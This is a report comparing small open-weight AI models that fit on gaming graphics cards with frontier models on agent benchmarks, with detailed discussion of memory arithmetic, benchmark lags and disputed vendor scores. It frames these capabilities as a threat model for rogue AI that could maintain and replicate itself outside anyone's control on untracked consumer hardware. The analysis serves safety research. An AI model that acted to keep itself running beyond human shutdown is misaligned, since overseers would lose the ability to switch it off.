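# How small open-weight models perform as agents compared with frontier models

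## What runs on a consumer graphics card, and how an agent works

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files or click buttons, then read the result and decide what to do next. The strongest agents run in data centres, on models whose developers keep the trained parameters (the weights) private. Others run on a gaming PC, using models with weights that anyone can download. The better of these models now carry out multi-step software work on a single graphics card.

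Could an AI running outside data centres, on hardware anyone can buy, keep itself running without human help? It would have to keep its server up, repair the installation when an update breaks it, and keep access to some computing power. This report calls this self-maintenance.

What runs on a consumer graphics card matters to people who study rogue AI, meaning AI that acts outside anyone's control, because it affects whether anybody could switch such a system off. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date, usually closed) needs data-centre hardware, whose owner can cut the power. Gaming cards sit in homes and offices all over the world, and nobody keeps a list of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) names self-replication and adaptation outside human control as a dangerous capability, alongside the autonomous development of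 chemical and biological weapons. A small open-weight model is easy to obtain and run, since nobody has to steal it and it fits on a cheap machine. It is much less clear whether such a model is competent enough to replicate and adapt on its own, which depends mostly on long, dull technical tasks of the kind that agent benchmarks are meant to test.

### How much fits in 24 GB

A model's parameters are numbers, and a graphics card runs the model fastest when all of them sit in the card's own memory. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits each. At that precision 27 billion parameters take 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantization, which rounds each parameter to a coarser value, brings the figure down. At 4 bits each:

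27 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 13.5 GB

Real files are somewhat larger. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists 55.6 GB for the full version of that model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 16.8 GB for the 4-bit version that Willison ran at home. The 4-bit version uses about 5 bits per parameter because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of parameters and keeps some sensitive layers at higher precision. Google warns in its documentation for the Gemma 4 models that lower-precision versions are less capable, though they may be good enough for a given task.

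A card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 or 4090, has about 7 GB left after loading a 17 GB model file. The model needs that space as working memory. It stores intermediate values for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text so far to avoid recomputing them, so the memory required grows with the text.

The layer layout that Qwen publishes for Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, is enough to work out how fast. Of its 64 layers, only 16 keep a full record of past tokens. Each of those 16 stores two sets of values (keys and values) for 4 attention heads, with 256 numbers per head. That makes 16 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers per token, or 65,536 bytes at 16 bits each. A context of 65,536 tokens, the setting Willison used, therefore takes 4.3 GB. The model's full native context of 262,144 tokens would take 17.2 GB, which calls for a second card or a compressed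 store. On one 24 GB card there is room for something like 100,000 tokens after the software takes its own share. (If all 64 layers kept a full record, the same space would hold a quarter as many.)

A consumer-GPU model is an open-weight model that fits on one or two gaming cards, usually at about 4 bits per parameter. That limits it to roughly 40 billion parameters, which is also where Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that published *Qwen3.8 27B*, ends its "small" class. The limit is not strict. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model with a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary system memory. Even at 4 bits, those weights take up 374 GB, which is more memory than an ordinary gaming PC has, so models of that size stay outside the class.

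A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This makes it faster than a dense model of the same size, but it saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the sub-networks. A name like 35B-A3B means that the model has 35 billion parameters in total and uses about 3 billion of them per token. According to its uploader, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B int4 AutoRound*, a 4-bit version of one such model, needs about 19.5 GB of memory, which one 24 GB card or two 12 GB cards can provide.

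These are the main models of the class in late 2026:

| Model | Developer | Design | Parameters | Weights at exactly 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Dense | 27B | 13.5 GB |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | Meta | Dense | 30B | 15 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Dense | 30.7B | 15.4 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Google | Mixture of experts | 26B, about 4B active | 13 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | BOSS Zhipin | Dense | 33B | 16.5 GB |
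| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | Mixture of experts | 26.4B, 3.4B active | 13.2 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | Mixture of experts | 35B, about 3B active, plus about 22B in add-ons | 17.5 GB, or 28.5 GB with add-ons |

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026, and newer small models are usually compared with it. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same month. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes the model as built for agent tasks on consumer hardware and distilled from Muse Spark, meaning that it was trained to imitate that larger model. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* argues that the fair comparison is with Qwen's dense 27B model rather than its mixture-of-experts sibling, because Muse Glimmer is also dense. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the 31B, 26B A4B and 12B models as suited to consumer cards and workstations.

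The two newest models in the table take up more memory than their names or a simple multiplication would suggest. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company trained most of that model's weights directly in a 4-bit format, yet the model takes up about 20 GB, partly because its last four layers stay at 8 bits. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists 35 billion parameters plus additional embeddings for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which came out on 4 December 2026, while Qwen's download page lists 57 billion in total. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* attributes the difference to about 20 billion parameters in tables that the model looks up by short runs of tokens and 2 billion in a component that predicts several tokens ahead. At 4 bits, the full model would not fit on a 24 GB card, but the lookup tables need little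 computation, so they can probably sit in ordinary system memory without slowing the model much.

### One task, step by step

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, supplies tools, runs the model's actions and manages its context. On a home computer, the harness might be Qwen Code, an open-source terminal agent, connected to a server program that has loaded the model's weights.

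Suppose a small Python project has a function that reads dates, and one of its tests fails on 29 February. The owner types "fix the failing test".

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the arguments it accepts, and the owner's request, then sends it to the server. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, here to run the test suite. The server picks the call out of the model's text (Qwen's launch commands for Qwen3.8 name a separate parser for this), and the harness runs the command and captures its output. If the model misspells the tool's name or leaves out an argument, the harness sends back an error message and the step is wasted.

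The harness adds the test output to the end of the transcript and sends the model the longer text. The output includes an error that points to line 41 of a file, so the model requests the file and the harness supplies it. The model then requests an edit that replaces one line with another. A typical editing tool looks for the exact old line, so if the model has copied it slightly wrong, the edit fails and the model has to recognize the failure and try again. Suppose the edit succeeds and the failing test passes when the model reruns it. A careful model also runs the other tests, and may have to do more reading and editing if the fix has broken one of them. The harness stops when the model writes a message with no tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

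In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model reads the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and continues. Fixing a bug like this one might take eight or ten turns, while a long task can take hundreds.

The model's only memory of earlier turns is what the harness and server include in its input, so ordinary settings can change how well the agent works. Qwen3.8 keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the transcript by default. Qwen recommends this for agents because it makes decisions more consistent and avoids repeated reasoning. Qwen also cautions that lowering the reasoning effort can make a task take longer overall, because less thorough analysis leads to more failures and retries.

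Speed is also a constraint, though perhaps a mild one when nobody is waiting for the agent to finish. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 110,000 tokens per task on average across a mixed set of tasks. At the 25.6 tokens a second that Willison got from the model's predecessor, writing that many would take about 72 minutes per task.

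In this loop, the model chooses the command, judges whether the output means success, and decides when to stop. The harness controls which tools exist, how much output the model sees, and what happens after a malformed request. The same model can therefore behave very differently in two harnesses, which matters when comparing models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before testing each new model for this record, its staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a suitable harness, and fix spurious failures.

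### Scoring an agent

The simplest score is task success, the share of tasks on which the agent reaches the goal. A verifier, usually a set of tests the agent cannot see, checks whether it did. In the example above, the verifier would also test other leap years, to catch an agent that had hard-coded the one date in the visible test.

Agents are erratic, and a model that solves a task on Monday may fail it on Tuesday, so evaluators often run several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then:

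pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 97%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 34%. Which measure matters for self-maintenance depends on whether the agent can recover from a failure. An agent can repeat a failed download until it works, so pass@k describes that situation well enough, provided the agent notices the failure. If it deletes its own weights and has no copy, it can't try again, so pass^k is much closer to describing a long series of such risks.

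Both formulas apply to a single task and give misleading results when applied to an average success rate over many tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, the average success rate is 50%. Applying the formulas to that average gives a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. The correct figures for this mixture are 62.5% and 37.5%, and no number of retries would raise pass@k above two thirds.

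A time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do each task, records how long they take, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against human time. In its simplest form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In examples from Kwa and colleagues, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took people 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-card code took 8 hours. They found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

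It is easy to misread a time horizon as the length of time an agent can run unattended. It measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier ones. Keeping a server alive for months is messy work, so a horizon from this suite probably flatters an agent that has to do it. METR publishes horizons mostly for frontier models, which leaves comparisons with small ones resting largely on four benchmarks:

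- SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to resolve a real issue report from an open-source Python project, on tasks that people have screened for fairness.
- SWE-bench Pro sets the same kind of job in larger codebases and several programming languages, often with changes across many files.
- Terminal-Bench sets a goal to reach from the command line, such as building a program from source or configuring a server.
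- OSWorld-Verified asks an agent to operate a desktop computer and its everyday applications, typically from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

Readers need a benchmark's version number to interpret a score. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 73% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 6% for the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

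## How many months small models trail the frontier

On most published tests, the best models that run on a consumer GPU score about as well as frontier models did five to twelve months earlier. The five-month figure comes from a developer's own coding scores, and the twelve-month figure comes from broader measures of ability. Long tasks matter most for self-maintenance, but there is much less evidence about them, and the gap there is probably wider.

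### Timing the gap

Researchers can measure the lag by setting thresholds on a benchmark, say every 5 percentage points, and timing how long after the first closed model crosses each threshold the first open model does. Averaging over many thresholds and benchmarks reduces the effect of lucky scores and of benchmarks that happen to suit one model.

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026. Qwen reported that it scored 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, matching Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Both models score above 55% but below 60%, so the lag at the 55% threshold is about five months.

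That figure could easily be off. The true lag is longer if another closed model crossed 55% before Opus 4.5, and shorter if an earlier small model also crossed it. The figure also depends on Qwen's own test, which averaged five runs and gave the agent up to three hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores. Vendors' scores are often higher than independent ones.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago frontier models first reached the performance that a small model has just matched. It doesn't show how long small models will take to match today's frontier, because the lag is still growing for any threshold that no small model has crossed.

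### Estimates for small and large open models

The only systematic estimate for the consumer-GPU class is more than a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* in August 2025. Its staff worked out the largest model that fits on one gaming card at about 4 bits per parameter (28 billion parameters for an RTX 4090, 40 billion for an RTX 5090). They then fitted one trend line to the best models under that limit and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between the lines in months:

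| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two chatbots' answers | 12.4 months |

These benchmarks mostly test question answering, and a model can do well on them without being able to finish a fifty-step task. Epoch also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens when it worked out what would fit, much less than an agent needs for a long task. It warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

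Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, shows no update for consumer cards up to the end of October 2026, but Epoch's newer data allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch lists as the hosted version of a 35B-A3B model, came out on 25 February 2026 and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 came out on 16 April 2025 and scores 147.3, so the frontier had passed the small model's level at least ten months earlier. I consider this weak evidence.

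Epoch's margin of error for the small model runs from 141.0 to 151.4, so the lag could be much shorter. A better model of the same size may also have existed at the time.

Large open models, which need data-centre hardware, stay closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open model can count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. The ten-month figure above uses something close to the strict rule, so small models may be about four months behind the best open models of any size.

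The choice of benchmark matters about as much as the choice of rule. The threshold method, applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, puts open models of any size 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. Epoch suggests that developers of open models tune more aggressively for public benchmarks. Hosting may also explain part of the difference, because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower an open model's score.

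### The gap on different kinds of work

Qwen's own tables allow a more direct comparison. Qwen published scores for its two recent 27B models, and Qwen published scores for the leading closed models alongside those of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. All of these date from August 2026 or earlier:

| Benchmark | Work | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
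| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 87.8 | 89.2 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| CoWorkBench | Long office tasks (Qwen's in-house test) | 61.0 | 70.7 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to large codebases | 53.5 | 61.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| JobBench | Professional job tasks | 21.8 | 33.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 24.0 | 30.8 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Agentic coding | 13.3 | 42.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

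Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a gaming card, is within 3 points of GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro but 31 points behind it on DeepSWE 1.1, though both benchmarks test coding agents. The SWE-bench Pro score alone could therefore lead readers to underestimate the gap. The DeepSWE comparison slightly favours the large models, because Qwen reported each one's better score from two harnesses but ran the small model in only one, though this is unlikely to explain 31 points.

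The small models are also improving quickly. The DeepSWE score of Qwen's 27B model rose from 13.3 to 42.2 between April and August 2026. Some of that progress probably comes from larger models. Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2 on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The latter is an open model about fifteen times its size, which Alibaba had released two months earlier.

Qwen3.8-27B has mixed results against Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model about six months older. It trails on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (73.0 against 78.2) and on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests writing a whole code repository from a description (42.3 against 47.6). It leads on SWE-bench Pro (61.7 against 53.4), but the Qwen team took the Opus score from Anthropic's report and ran its own model on a corrected version of the benchmark.

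There is hardly any gap on at least one agent benchmark, τ³-Banking, which tests how well models handle simulated bank customers' requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) gives 51.3% as the best score of any model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives 48.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and 37.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen may have trained heavily on this kind of task. A single lag in months hides such large differences between benchmarks.

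Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since August, so the table's closed-model columns understate the current frontier. Alibaba's newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is a day old and may narrow the gap again.

### Where the gap opens as tasks get harder

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) investigates when small models stop being good enough. Its 30 tasks are in six tiers of five, and each tier adds one new demand. All the tasks use the same eight simple tools and a small invented database, with no internet or file system. This removes many of the incidental difficulties of real computer work, so the tasks mainly test how well a model chooses and combines tool calls.

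They tested 16 open-weight models, from 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, and scored 16,542 runs in total. The strongest open model overall was Gemma 4 26B:

| Tier | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Make one tool call | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Use one call's result in the next | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| Choose a branch from a result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
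| Combine sources that conflict | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Plan under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| All tiers | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The overall tie between Gemma and GPT-5 is fairly reliable, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. It partly reflects the easy tiers, where Gemma's lead in following instructions makes up for its losses elsewhere. Each of the three middle tiers has only 45 paired runs, which is too few to show whether the models are equal. GPT-5 is clearly better only in the planning tier, where it passed just 5 of 49 runs.

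The two models also failed the planning tasks differently. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of runs and called tools that didn't exist in another 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool, but it stopped before finishing in 39% of runs and made a plan but hardly acted on it in 24%.

Size explains little of this. Ministral-3 8B passed 16% of planning runs, more than either of the larger models, and a 14B model from the same family did worse than the 8B in nearly every tier. On one planning task, adding an instruction that the model must submit its answer raised Ministral-3 8B's score from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. Without the instruction, it had done the work but written the answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. The same instruction didn't help Gemma or GPT-5, which failed before reaching the point of submitting an answer.

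Gemma 4's tie with GPT-5 on AgentFloor is a tie with an older frontier model, released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. The benchmark is also limited to short tasks. Its hardest tier allows ten steps, while a real agent may take hundreds. Small models start to fail even on these short tasks.

### Longer tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has directly compared performance on short and long tasks, but only for large open models and only in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

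The short tasks were 70 exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That is a lag of four months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag was five months.

For the long tasks, AISI built simulated company networks and had each model attempt a whole attack. The attack on one network requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model of its time.

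So the lag grew by about three months for GLM-5.2 and at least two for DeepSeek on longer tasks. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Still, the pattern matches AgentFloor's, in a more realistic setting and with much stronger models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on its own index of cyber ability.

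The longest tasks are in *SWE-Marathon*, where Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects with expert time estimates of 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler in Rust or building a working copy of Slack. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of runs, although the models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Of 526 sampled failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to the agent, 42% ended with code that didn't work and 31% ran out of time. Nearly all showed signs of poor checking, so better testing by the agent might have caught the fault before it submitted. The open models in the study were all far too large to run on a consumer GPU. A model small enough to do so would presumably score close to zero, but nobody seems to have tested one.

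### Scores at different sizes

Comparisons between companies mix the effect of size with the effect of training. The K2 Team's family of models separates them better, because its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models learned from the same 22 trillion tokens of text in the main phase of training:

| Model size | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified | BFCL v4 (tool calling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 62.6 | – | – |
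| 7B | 44.6 | 72.4 | 67.0 |
| 3.7B | 39.7 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 0.9B | – | – | 28.0 |

Scores on terminal tasks fall 18 points from 32B to 7B, but only 5 more from 7B to 3.7B. Tool calling barely changes between 7B and 3.7B, then drops sharply at 0.9B. The 0.9B model was also trained on less than a quarter as much text, so size is not the only cause of that drop.

The fall from 32B to 7B may understate the effect of size, because the K2 Team used reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes) on its 7B and 3.7B models but not on its 32B model. On τ³-Banking the 7B model scores slightly higher than the 32B, at 25.8% against 24.1%. Qwen3.8-27B scores about twice as high as either, and higher than the K2 Team's 375B model (34.0%). Between roughly 7 and 40 billion parameters, training seems to matter at least as much as size.

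### Time horizons

METR's time horizons would be the most useful measure for this question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The frontier horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

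Apparently no one has published a time horizon for any current model of 40 billion parameters or fewer. The closest available measurement is for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model of about a trillion parameters released in November 2025. METR put its horizon at roughly an hour, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. That is a lag of more than eight months, even for a model about thirty times too large for a gaming graphics card.

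A rough guess for small models is possible if their lag on METR's tasks resembles their lag elsewhere:

small model's horizon ≈ frontier horizon ÷ 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the frontier horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a model 6 months behind would have a horizon of 8.5 hours, and one 12 months behind would have a horizon of 2.7 hours. The Kimi result suggests that the 12-month lag is more accurate, and a small model could well be further behind. At 80% reliability the horizon would be about a fifth as long, or around half an hour for a 12-month lag.

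By the same formula, the gap in task length can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a model ten months behind the frontier could handle tasks about a third as long. At the current, faster pace, it could handle tasks only about a seventh as long. The small model is still improving as fast in absolute terms as the frontier did ten months earlier, and for self-maintenance its own horizon matters more than its distance from the frontier.

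## Why published scores and independent tests disagree

Most of the coding-agent scores given so far for small models come from Qwen, which makes the models. Outside testers who ran the same models on the same terminal benchmarks mostly got scores 11 to 17 points lower. Much of the difference probably comes from how much time and computing power each tester allowed, though nobody has established why some pairs of scores differ.

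### One model, scores from 40% to 60%

The clearest case is Qwen3.6-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the result behind the five-month lag calculated earlier. Qwen's model card reports a score of 59.3%. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model as a baseline for training experiments. Its first version reported 39.6%, according to the commentary *Don't Just Look at 42.7%*, and its revised version reports 42.7%.

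A Hugging Face user has since run something close to the experiment that would explain this. zhiyuanhusf (2026), in *TB2 evaluation progress*, tested the model in Terminus-2, the harness Qwen had used, under two sets of limits:

| Tester | Harness | Limits per task | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Terminus-2 | 3 hours, 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory | 5 | 59.3% |
| zhiyuanhusf | Terminus-2 | 12 times the default time, 24 cores, 48 GB | 1 | roughly 58–60% |
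| zhiyuanhusf | Terminus-2 | Benchmark defaults | 1 | about 45.5% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Their own, adapted from mini-SWE-agent | Default time | 3 | 42.7% |

The user roughly reproduced Qwen's score with generous limits, but the score fell by about 14 points with the benchmark's own limits. That drop is most of the 17-point gap between Qwen's score and the Tmax team's.

Two single runs are not much evidence, so it's worth checking how far chance could move them. If an agent's average success rate over n tasks is p, the standard deviation of one run's score is at most:

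√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 89 tasks and a success rate of 45%, the standard error is 5.3 points for one run and about 7.5 points for the difference between two such runs. The real figures are lower because an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, so a gap of 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. *Don't Just Look at 42.7%* also cites a 44.94% result in Terminus-2 from the Tmax project's GitHub page, although this may come from the same user.

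The two configurations differed in concurrency as well as time limits. The user ran 8 tasks at once under the generous limits and 20 under the defaults. Up to four tasks in each generous run never produced a result. Some ran for 8 to 14 hours, far longer than Qwen allowed.

Time limits can affect scores because an agent spends much of its time waiting for programs to compile, packages to install and small models to train. On a slow machine, it can run out of time before it has made any mistake. Ivison and colleagues noticed that installations often finished faster on a commercial sandbox service than on their own machines, which led to fewer timeouts. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a difference of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the best- and worst-resourced setups.

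Which score to use depends on the question. Official leaderboard entries can't change time limits or resources, as Codesota's *Terminal-Bench* notes, so Qwen's 59.3% would not qualify. Anthropic also kept the default time limits when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of that result. For comparisons with frontier models, the scores in the low to mid 40s are fairer. An agent looking after its own server has no such deadline, though, and for self-maintenance the score with three hours per task may be closer to the truth. (Few gaming PCs have 32 processor cores, so it is still somewhat flattering.)

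The lower score lengthens the lag, but by less than the 17-point gap suggests. At 42.7%, Qwen3.6-27B crosses the 40% threshold but not the 55% one. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before the Qwen model. It scored 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness and 41.5% in OpenHands, according to figures collected in *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*. Those scores put the lag at about eight months. In Terminus-2, however, GPT-5 scored only 35.2%, about 10 points below the small model's score there under default limits, so by that comparison the lag is shorter. The lag on this benchmark seems to be between five and eight months.

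### The footnotes to Qwen3.8-27B's scores

Qwen's notes on how it tested the newer Qwen3.8-27B matter most for SWE-bench Pro. The small model scored 61.7 on corrected tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6's score of 53.4 comes from Anthropic's own report. The two models may also have used different harnesses, because Qwen ran every model except Opus in Claude Code, with a 256,000-token context.

In Qwen's previous model card, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.1 on the corrected tasks. Opus 4.6 is newer, so it would probably do at least as well under the same conditions. If it did, the small model's lead would shrink from 8.3 points to 4.6 or less, and could vanish.

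Qwen3.6-27B scores 53.5 on this benchmark on both cards, although the older card describes an internal harness with a 200,000-token context and the newer one describes Claude Code with 256,000. It seems more likely that Qwen carried over the old score than that the two setups produced identical results. If so, the gain from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8 on this benchmark includes some effect of the harness.

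For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the card lists the harness but not the time limit, hardware or number of runs, all of which Qwen had published for the previous model.

The notes on two other benchmarks show how much a tester can decide. For NL2Repo-Bench, the repository-writing test, Qwen blocked commands that would download the finished repository. For QwenSWEBench, its own private coding benchmark, Qwen allowed eight hours per task and averaged three runs. Qwen3.8-27B leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points there (79.0 to 63.8) but trails it by 5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 15-point lead deserves less weight because outsiders can't easily check a company's private benchmark.

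None of these conditions match a gaming PC very well. Qwen reports no scores for a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, and its published results presumably come from the full 16-bit weights. A single 24 GB card also has room for only about 100,000 tokens of context, by the estimate given earlier, while Qwen used 256,000 in its coding tests. Qwen advised users of the previous model to keep at least 128,000 tokens available to preserve its reasoning ability. Two cards, or a compressed store of past tokens, would solve the context problem. The effect of 4-bit weights on scores in long agent tasks is harder to estimate.

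### The dispute over reasoning effort

Qwen3.8-27B has three levels of reasoning effort and defaults to the highest, xhigh. In a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, a user accused Qwen of tuning for benchmarks, complaining that long reasoning makes the scores look good while the results table leaves out the time and tokens it takes.

Another user replied that the comparison was fair because Opus 4.6 was also running at maximum effort. That is a valid point, though a limited one. Qwen also documents the default in the model card's instructions. Outside testers use high settings too. Qubrid cites a score of 52 for the model on Artificial Analysis' composite index, and that score is for maximum effort.

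In Qwen's table, the small model beats Opus 4.6 on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming (90.3 against 88.8), and on IFBench, a test of following instructions (79.5 against 62.5). Neither benchmark is Alibaba's, which contradicts another complaint in the thread, that the model wins only on Alibaba's own benchmarks.

The point about cost holds up better. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a set of independent test results, includes the resources each model used:

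| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 270,000 | 6 min 23 s | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 200,000 | 7 min 7 s | $0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.4% | 1,120,000 | 14 min 53 s | $0.68 |

The small model used about four times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 and, on rented hardware, cost more per task. Most of those tokens were probably text the model reread on each turn. On a home machine, the limiting factor is how fast the model generates text. At the 25.6 tokens a second mentioned earlier, it would generate only about 23,000 tokens in 15 minutes. A gaming PC running the model at full effort under the benchmark's default limits would probably time out often and score well below 58%.

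Turning the effort down is not an easy fix, because Qwen warns that shallow analysis can lead to more failures and retries. Working slowly and thoroughly is reasonable for an agent with no deadline.

### How far to trust the independent tests

Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Vals AI measured 58.4%. Both used a Terminus harness. The 15-point gap is about as large as the drop zhiyuanhusf saw after switching Qwen3.6-27B to the default limits. Vals AI also scored Qwen3.7-Plus, another Alibaba model, 11 points lower than Qwen did. These gaps suggest that Qwen again gave its models more time or more powerful machines than the defaults allow, but this is a guess because Qwen hasn't published the settings.

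Vals AI could also have made a mistake. One way to check is to compare its results with those of Terminal-Bench's maintainers, who ran or verified the entries on their own leaderboard. The 13 entries available around mid-2026 include no model that fits on a gaming card, but seven combinations of model and harness appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Harness | Terminal-Bench | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
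| Claude Fable 5 | Terminus 2 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminus 2 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
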